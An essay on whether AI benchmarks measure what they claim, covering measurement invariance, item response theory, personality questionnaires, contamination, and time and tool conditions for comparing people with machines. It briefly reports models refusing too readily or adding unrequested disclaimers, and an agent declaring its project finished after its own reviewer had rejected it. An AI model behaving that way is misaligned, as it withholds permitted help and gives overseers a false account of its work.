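A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how well researchers have established the link between language models' benchmark scores and the qualities the benchmarks are meant to measure. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To support their results, 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar quality, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

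More than two thirds of the papers lacked a comparison with a realistic setting, which is the closest thing to the check that the argument requires. The figures are approximate because most papers had a single main reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people reviewed. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and those may be better or worse.

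Desai and colleagues (2026) directly tested 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety-related qualities such as bias. They dropped eight, four because scores were saturated and four because rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. In bAbI, one of the format-dependent benchmarks, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

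Besides comparing rankings, Desai and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability and difficulty from right and wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate abilities predicted the models' answers better than one shared ability did. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using two abilities improved the score by an average of 0.011 when a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. Separating knowledge from reasoning therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

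When the researchers used answer format and concept to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). A benchmark labelled as a reasoning test may therefore agree with another benchmark mainly because both are multiple-choice.

### Objections to the argument

Most people who read a benchmark score want to predict how a system will do on something else, and the system's method affects that prediction. Users of the Microsoft system wanted to read articles, and its score on separate sentences was a poor guide to how well it handled whole articles. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines really think or understand. Still, someone who only wants to use a system may not care how it works, and Levesque and colleagues took this view of their own test. They expected a system to need explicit knowledge of the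 world, but if statistics over large collections of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". That is reasonable when the test is the same task people want the system to do, as in chess, where a program that wins is a good one however it chooses its moves.

A more serious objection is that models that rank high on one capability test usually rank high on others, as they did in the data of Desai and colleagues. Their main findings also held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and the 26 released after it. If one general ability explains most scores, a high score is evidence of that ability even when the method has changed somewhat. The link between test scores and general ability does seem to survive in part, so a new model's score may still support some wider claims.

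But all 53 models were language models trained to follow instructions, so the agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence about other kinds of system. Deep Blue, for example, was the best chess player in the world but would have failed every test other than chess. Rankings also don't show how well any model would do outside the tests. If familiarity with exam questions raises scores on all the benchmarks, they will agree with one another and still overstate what models can do elsewhere.

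Methods often change gradually, without a clean break between paradigms, but even a small change can make a large difference to a score, and perhaps to its meaning. Winograd scores rose from near guessing to 90% in about three years, which Kocijan and colleagues describe as a very short time. Yet the successful systems of 2019 used the same kind of pre-trained language model that had failed in 2018, with more or better training. Gradual change does make checking easier. When a new system closely resembles one that researchers have already checked, much of the old evidence still applies, and they can concentrate on what has changed, for example by rewording questions or scoring them in pairs. They need a full check when the resemblance is weak.

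### Kuhn on rival paradigms

The word "paradigm" entered discussions like this through Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common standard that would let scientists settle the choice between them step by step. One of his reasons was that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain what causes attraction between bodies. Newton's theory took the attraction as given, and many rejected it for that reason. Kuhn's other reasons were that old terms change meaning in a new paradigm, and that scientists trained in different paradigms see different things when they look at the same situation. In a 1969 postscript, he denied that this makes the choice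 irrational, arguing that scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but may weigh them differently.

The disagreement about problems has a fairly close parallel in AI. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) thought one could write the field's history as a series of tasks, such as game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis. These tasks suited programs that worked with explicit rules and symbols. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. ImageNet's large supply of labelled photographs likewise suited deep networks, and written exams suited language models.

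Ensmenger argues that the success of search in chess drew researchers away from methods that might have been more widely useful. He compares chess to the fruit fly in genetics, which was so convenient for studying inheritance that work on how embryos develop suffered.

The parallel has limits, because AI researchers with different methods have often accepted the same test. Levesque and colleagues hoped that their schemas would encourage work on representing knowledge explicitly, but language models, which came from a rival approach, solved them. Everyone accepted that the models had chosen the right nouns but disagreed about what that meant, which is closer to Kuhn's point about changing meanings than to his point about problems. Benchmark makers also sometimes choose problems because current methods do badly on them. Sakaguchi and colleagues used RoBERTa to remove problems that were easy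 for systems like RoBERTa, so WinoGrande's difficulty was partly specific to the language models of 2019.

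## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

A test can be harder for one group of people than for another for reasons unrelated to what it measures, just as WinoGrande's filtering made it especially hard for certain language models. For example, a maths exam with long written problems understates the mathematical ability of pupils who are still learning the language. Psychologists check for this problem by testing for measurement invariance. In principle, the same check can show whether a person's score and a machine's score mean the same thing.

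### Measurement invariance

A test is measurement invariant if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. The psychologist William Meredith gave a widely used definition in 1993. Let X be the score, ξ the true level of the trait and g the group:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, meaning how likely each score is. The left side is the distribution for members of group g whose trait level is y, and the right side is the distribution for everyone at that level. Two groups can still have different average scores on an invariant test, as long as the difference comes from the trait.

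Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers assume a model of how it affects the answers. A common choice is the factor model, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write for question i as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept αᵢ is the average score on the question when the trait level is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The noise εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or a distraction.

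Researchers fit the model to each group separately and compare the results. Full invariance requires the same loadings, intercepts and distribution of noise in both groups. If only the loadings match, the test has metric invariance, a weaker property. Suppose a question has a loading of 1.5 in both people and machines, but an intercept of 2 in people and 1 in machines. At a trait level of 4, people score 8 on average and machines score 7. Gains are comparable, because a gain of three points means two more units of the trait in either group. Scores are not comparable, because an 8 corresponds to a level of 4 in a person and about 4.7 in a machine. If the machines' loading were 0.5, even gains would not be comparable, since three points would mean two units in people and six in machines. Claims that a system has reached human level compare scores, so equal loadings are not enough to support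 them.

The method can detect only questions that behave differently from the rest of the test. If something other than ability lowered machines' scores on every question in the same pattern that lower ability would, researchers could not tell from the answers alone which was the cause.

### Equal totals from different answers

Suppose a test has ten questions that people find easy and ten that they find hard. A person and a model get the same total in opposite ways:

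| | Easy questions right (of 10) | Hard questions right (of 10) | Total | Expected total with 16 easy and 4 hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Model | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8.4 |

The person and the model get the same score only because the test has as many easy questions as hard ones. On a test with more easy questions, the person would get almost twice the model's score if their success rates on each kind of question stayed the same.

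The simplest version of item response theory, which *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) sets out, makes the chance of a right answer depend only on the gap between a test-taker's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If b is −1.5 for the easy questions and +1.5 for the hard ones, a test-taker with an ability of 0.67 should get about nine easy questions and three hard ones right, as the person did. This version estimates ability from the total score alone, so the model also gets 0.67. Yet a test-taker with that ability would get three or fewer of the easy questions right only about once in 90,000 attempts. The difficulties estimated from people are wrong for this model. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

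Real systems also reach similar totals in different ways. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), which covers 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions, two models had totals only 14 answers apart but succeeded on different questions. Some of these differences arise because models tend to do better when the right answer is, say, "Yes". More detailed versions of item response theory give some questions more weight than others, so they can separate models with equal totals. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) reports that models with the same accuracy on medical benchmarks differed in estimated ability by up to two units, enough to raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to 88%.

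### Personality questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should develop tests for AI systems instead of using human tests to attribute human traits to them. Psychologists choose a test's questions and scoring by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the scoring may not apply to it. The model also may not have the trait being tested. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might produce a number but could not measure a pulse.

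As an example, Sühr and colleagues compare how strongly one item in a standard personality test is related to open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The item asks whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). When the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

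This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a hundred runs of one model are like one person taking the test a hundred times, and a person's open-mindedness hardly changes between sittings. The loading could therefore be low even if GPT-4 had a stable personality. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because the answers to them didn't vary, and they acknowledge that treating repeated runs as a population is disputable.

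*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. It used five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. The personality scales mix forward and reverse items. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a person's neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

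Someone whose answers reflect the trait will agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other. Someone who tends to pick high numbers whatever the question will agree with both. If θ is the trait, b the tendency to answer high or low, and m the midpoint of the scale, the average answers are:

forward items: θ + b

reverse items: 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person with a trait level of 4 and no tendency to agree regardless of content averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items. A model with a trait level of 3 and a tendency to agree that adds 1 point to each rating averages 4 on both. The two averages should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in the tendency to agree.

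Across the five personality scales, correlations between forward and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. If the correlation is ρ, the tendency to choose high numbers accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. A high neuroticism score on a questionnaire with only forward items may therefore indicate anxiety in a person but only a preference for high numbers in a model.

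The usual check on a questionnaire, whether answers to its items are consistent with one another, would not reveal the problem. The models' answers were more consistent than people's on measures with few or no reverse items, but their consistency fell to about zero on measures with equal numbers of regular and reverse items. Five models each gave the same answer to every personality item, but the correlations stayed positive (+0.55 to +0.74) without them.

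Of the 56 models, 46 were fairly small, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had weaker tendencies, about as strong as the typical person's on two of the five personality scales and roughly twice as strong on two others. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the problem may be shrinking as models improve.

A questionnaire can also give a model fairly stable scores that are a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. Small changes of wording had little effect on the answers, although reversing the order of the options had more. The models also did related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Their test scores did not match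 their behaviour in these tasks, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative.

New items written for AI systems do not necessarily solve this. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models formed five consistent traits. But the correlation between the models' scores on these traits and human ratings of their behaviour averaged only 0.09, with wordiness a partial exception at 0.40. The problem may be asking models to describe themselves, whatever the items are about.

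Personality questionnaires are harder to apply to machines than ability tests are. They have no right answers, and many items, such as whether the respondent likes parties, assume a body or a social life. They also rely on self-description, whereas an arithmetic test has the test-taker do the arithmetic. These questionnaires' failures are therefore only weak evidence that ability tests fail too, and Sühr and colleagues' position needs separate support for ability tests.

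### Which questions people and machines find hard

If an ability test is invariant between people and machines, roughly the same questions should be hard for both. But AI systems often have a jagged profile, succeeding at tasks that people find hard and failing at tasks that people find easy.

*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with medical students on the same 7,485 exam questions, using results from 119,878 student sittings. On questions without images, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 in the first of the two exams and 0.33 in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of difficulty for both, and 0 would mean no relationship.

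In the first exam, 128 of these 3,227 questions were hard for students, meaning that at most 30% answered correctly, and 93 were hard for models, meaning that at least two of the leading models got them wrong. Only 12 questions were in both sets. Chance alone would have produced about four, so the two kinds of difficulty were related but far from the same. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on the questions that were hard for students, who averaged 22% on them. On the questions that were hard for models, it scored 85% and students averaged 56%.

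The correlations are low partly because the best systems made so few mistakes on text questions that there was little variation left to compare. Students and models differ more clearly on questions with images. In the first exam, the students' error rate rose from 28.8% on text questions to 35.7% on those with images, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.7% to 17.5%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 models on 19 kinds of simple task. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

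This negative correlation probably exaggerates the general pattern. The researchers sought mismatches by collecting tasks that looked easy to people but that at least one model had failed. They also calculated people's accuracy on all 315 candidate questions but the models' accuracy on only the 136 they kept. The result shows that people and models can differ sharply in which tasks are hard for them, but not how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

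*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia article, while people did about as well with or without one. A question can therefore be hard for a model because little of its training text covered the answer, even if many people know it.

Other studies have found that human difficulty predicts AI errors fairly well. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks. They estimated how often people would expect to fail at each one. The models' accuracy fell clearly as this difficulty rose, except for one model family on additions, but the models were not reliable at any level of difficulty.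 GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still failed at some very easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues left out reasoning models, but later work suggests that the relationship did not disappear. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed, so the shared order of difficulty did not limit it to puzzles that people could solve. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the performance of people and language models across 19 pairings of a task with a language. For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of difficulty and model error rates.

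Harder questions usually take people longer, so another comparison is whether reasoning models also write more before answering them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), models reasoned at greater length on questions about the likeliest explanation of something when people took longer to answer those questions, even after allowing for question length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a similar match in arithmetic. Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the larger of two models showed much the same pattern. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when people and models judged made-up words.

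The strength of the relationship seems to depend on what makes a question hard. Zhou and colleagues' additions ranged from one digit to a hundred, and longer sums give both people and models more chances to make a mistake. Obscure facts or unclear pictures also make exam questions hard, and these affect people and models differently. Even a close match would not prove that people and models solve problems the same way. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) makes this point about sentences that confuse both.

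### Human groups on a scale built from AI scores

Putting people and machines on one scale can produce odd results when they differ in what they find difficult. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used scores on many benchmarks to jointly estimate the capability of AI models and the difficulty of the benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, later used published human baselines to add human groups to the data as if they were models.

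With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the domain experts and the skilled generalists. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense benchmarks, such as SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions on which the average human scored 83.7%. AI systems had historically done badly on these benchmarks, so they counted as difficult on the scale, and doing well on them raised people's overall scores a lot. The skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests outside their own fields, such as GPQA Diamond, on which they scored 21.9%.

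The Lab then removed eight benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones, on which people and AI systems find roughly the same things hard. The groups now came out in the expected order:

| Group | Example of the people behind the scores | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers on MMLU | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | PhD-level scientists from other fields on GPQA Diamond | 1.54 |
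| Domain expert | PhD-level scientists in the right field on GPQA Diamond | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Teams working together on FrontierMath | 2.97 |
| Top performer | A triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the MATH benchmark | 4.53 |

On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 2.54, level with the domain experts, and GPT-5 was at 2.81, just below the committee.

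Missing data explains part of the original result. Average people had no scores on the hardest benchmarks, so the data didn't show how badly they would do there. When the Lab filled such gaps with estimates, most expert groups rose above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. Since the added scores were guesses, this doesn't show how much of the problem better data would solve.

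The Lab removed the eight benchmarks because people and AI systems disagreed about what was difficult, so the sensible order that followed is not independent evidence that people and AI systems belong on one scale. The remaining benchmarks also leave out much of what people do better than machines. The Lab's finding that AI passed the average human in late 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests, as the Lab says. Most groups had only two to four scores, so a single unusual baseline could move a group considerably.

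### Differences between kinds of AI system

Invariance can also fail between AI systems. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 in chemistry. Extra training on legal questions could therefore raise a model's total score a good deal without making it more intelligent in general. Two models with the same total score may have received very different amounts of it.

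A change of paradigm could have a larger effect, but some evidence suggests that similar questions are hard for older language models and reasoning models. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* compares the two kinds of model on 702 multiple-choice questions at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy generally fell with difficulty for both. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 97.9% on the easiest level to 85.7% on the hardest, and GPT-4 scored more than 20 percentage points lower at every level. The models also ranked in a similar order across 12 topics. But these are averages over groups of questions, so opposite changes on individual questions could cancel out.

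The tendency of strong models to do well on most benchmarks is weaker evidence. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. But when newer models are better at almost everything, scores on different benchmarks will rise together even if the benchmarks relate differently to that factor in older and newer models. The factor may not be intelligence in the human sense either. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of another leaderboard in which the main factor was correlated with models' number of parameters.

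More direct evidence of a change comes from running one model with different amounts of reasoning. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model got all four right on four tries each. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon did this for 55.1% of the sets in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 66.8% of those in vision. With more reasoning, the figures were 97.5% and 69.9%. Mathematics and symbol manipulation went from being the harder subject to the easier one, so a combined score would mean different things at the two settings. Gemini 4 Neon changed less, and its overall result was almost the same at both settings.

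A test is sometimes not invariant because its score combines several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score, 13 questions were noticeably harder for one company's models than for the other's. When the researchers used separate scores for ordinary requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text, only one such question remained.

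## Fair conditions for comparing people and machines

Even a test that suits people and machines equally well gives a misleading comparison if they take it under different conditions. Schools avoid this by giving every pupil the same questions, time and permitted aids. Matching conditions is harder when one test-taker is a program, because "two hours" or "no practice beforehand" can mean quite different things for a program and a person.

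### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has slipped. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction. When a machine fails at something people can do, it may lack the ability, or the test may have kept it from using an ability it has.

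Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a lack of ability from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed them objects, they stared longer at those floating without support than at those resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected things to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because of the shape of their vocal tract, so one project taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

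Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles for machines and illustrates each with a study of image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a neural network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, only larger changes fooled them. People who briefly saw these altered pictures also tended to see a dog.

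Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People given such a list to choose from agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes requires different material for people and machines. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the piece shrinks below a critical size. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When researchers selected pieces by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy also fell suddenly.

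One difference survived this kind of scrutiny. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of answers explained the gap, so Firestone took it as a real difference in competence. The researchers who found it attributed the failure to the networks' one-way design, in which later layers send nothing back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning tasks might not require such feedback. The failure may therefore have been specific to those networks and the way they were trained.

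### Lampinen's study of nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on such difficult sentences, and people did better. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined the result in 2023. The human subjects had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences without any introduction. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those people were tested on.

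The original study had trained people on the task but given the models no examples. The examples later given to the models may have taught them the task instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the training may also have taught people the task. The two kinds of preparation still differed, because people learned from feedback on their own answers, while the models read correct answers.

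Explanations of this kind can be too convenient, because almost any failure can be blamed on the test conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models had matched or beaten the average person on these, but did worse when researchers reordered the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. This reply is useful because it can be tested. If it is right, a model with such a tool should solve the reordered puzzles, and if the model still fails, the failure needs another explanation.

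### An idealised human standard

Researchers can also misjudge the human side of a comparison. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. In some animal research, children took tests on a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees took them with strangers behind Plexiglas. The researchers overlooked this difference because they assumed that human performance did not depend on such support.

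Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more training data than people. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, learned from over 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that critics undercount people's examples. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, at ten to twelve images a second, though this may look like one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands. This count is rough because nobody knows how much an infant learns from each view or replay. Lee would have had to replay every game about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

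*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 117 people who answered questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A machine that scored 80% on such tests would match the answer key more often than people do, but it would look flawed if the human score were assumed to be 100%. The researchers deliberately chose subjective topics, so people would probably agree with the answer key more often in a subject like arithmetic.

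### Instructions, tools and prior exposure

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. Identical instructions may still not be equally clear to both. People can usually guess what an experimenter wants, while a model may lose the point for giving a correct answer in the wrong format, as happened with the one-word answers on bAbI. Similarly, a person who has done many tests may need no examples where a model needs several.

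Tools are difficult to match between people and AI systems because it isn't obvious where a system ends and its tools begin. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that counting the tools as part of the system is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They still prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and people will use it as a whole.

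The software around a model can change its score considerably. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Anthropic's coding software and 44.7% in the researchers' software, but it used two to three times as much text in Anthropic's. When the researchers removed an instruction to improve the agents through repeated testing, the model used about the same amount of text in both and scored higher in the researchers' software (55.7%) than in Anthropic's (51.7%).

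Prior exposure is the hardest condition to match. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a driver looking for pedestrians can't set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians look and behave, whereas a program trained only to detect them has no such knowledge. Language models often have the opposite advantage, since they have read more than any person could, possibly including the test itself. Researchers call this contamination. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions and would get a share a of the others right, then

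score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that would normally get 60% of questions right scores 68% if it remembers a fifth of the answers. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam and withheld the rest. Testing can also expose private questions, because a model that runs on another company's computers receives them there. METR, which tests AI agents, runs open models on its private tasks only through companies that don't keep the data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Keeping questions private prevents a model from remembering the exact answers, but it may still have practised on very similar questions.

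Researchers can at least choose how much practice to allow people. *VISTA* (2026) describes a video-game benchmark with two human players, both computer science graduate students. One had never seen the games, while the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both had the same limit of 100 actions per task as the AI agents. *VISTA* compares the agents with the novice, which is reasonable for a system new to the games, but a language model trained on text about similar games is not quite a novice.

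### Time, attempts and cost

Human time limits vary widely even within one field. The game studies that *VISTA* describes allowed people from two minutes to half an hour per game. People and machines can also do different amounts of work in the same time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. Equal conditions can also be inadequate for both. One reader of *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgment about AI safety research proposals, calculated that the human judges had about ten minutes per proposal, while the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The reader doubted that either had the resources to form a considered opinion.

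A program can easily make repeated, independent attempts at a task, while a person remembers the previous attempt and gets tired. The scoring rule also matters more as the number of attempts increases. A system with a 50% chance of solving a problem scores 50% on one try, 94% if any of four tries counts, and 6% if all four have to be right. Srivastava and colleagues strictly take the lowest score across three separately built agents for each test case, so a single unusable agent reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

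People and machines can also be compared at equal cost. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and an agent costs $5. Two hours of work then costs $200 for the expert and $10 for the agent. For $200, the agent could work for 40 hours or make 20 separate two-hour attempts. The winner at equal cost may therefore differ from the winner at equal time, and readers need both results to see whether it does.

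### Test-time compute and RE-Bench

Since reasoning models arrived, a curve of score against test-time compute has described a model's performance better than a single score. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. However, o1 cost nearly six times as much and was 30 times slower.

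The effect of extra computation is clearest when nothing else changes. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that repeats an internal calculation as many times as the tester chooses. On one WinoGrande sentence, it preferred the wrong noun after a few repetitions and the right one after more. Its early failure was therefore poor evidence that it lacked the ability to pick the right noun.

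On RE-Bench, a 2024 test of research tasks in machine learning, whether AI or people did better depended on the time limit. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Neither result shows which is better at research regardless of the time allowed.

The agents of 2024 showed that crossover, but later evaluations suggest it was not a fixed feature of AI. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents still typically stopped improving after about nine hours, then spent much of their effort on retries and similar experiments. But *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes an agent that started more slowly than two others and kept improving after they had largely levelled off. Where an agent levels off therefore depends partly on how its developers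 organize its work.

More time can also change what an agent appears to be good at. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for another model. One agent's score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because it had time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty. The group of tasks on which it did best also changed.

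Testers can't use an agent's score two hours into a longer run as its score on a two-hour test. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent's scores after the same number of hours varied considerably with the time limit it was given, although its instructions were otherwise almost identical. The agent apparently adjusted how much it explored to fit the limit. People may well do the same, so for a fair comparison, testers have to tell both sides the limit in advance.

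Some agents don't use all the time they are given. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software used only about half of its allotted time on average, while the other agents typically used all of theirs. One of the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. According to a note on another benchmark's leaderboard, testers prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. This probably makes the result a better measure of what the model can do, but a worse measure of what it does when left alone.

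### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues tested repeated attempts on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four variants, and each of the 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 tries on a set right only 86% of the time on average.

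For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries picked at random from the six were all correct:

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct tries, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. A model that is right five times out of six, or 83% of the time, has a consistency of only 5/15, or 33%. The score for the set is the product of the results for the four variants.

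Models with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. A model with a 97% chance of success on every try would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of sets (0.97¹⁶). A model that always solved 97% of the questions and never solved the other 3% would succeed in 88% of sets if no two of the unsolved questions were in the same set. The best models succeeded in 86% of sets, which suggests that most of their mistakes came from a few questions they nearly always got wrong. Users can learn to avoid these predictable failures, but they can guard against random ones only by checking every answer.

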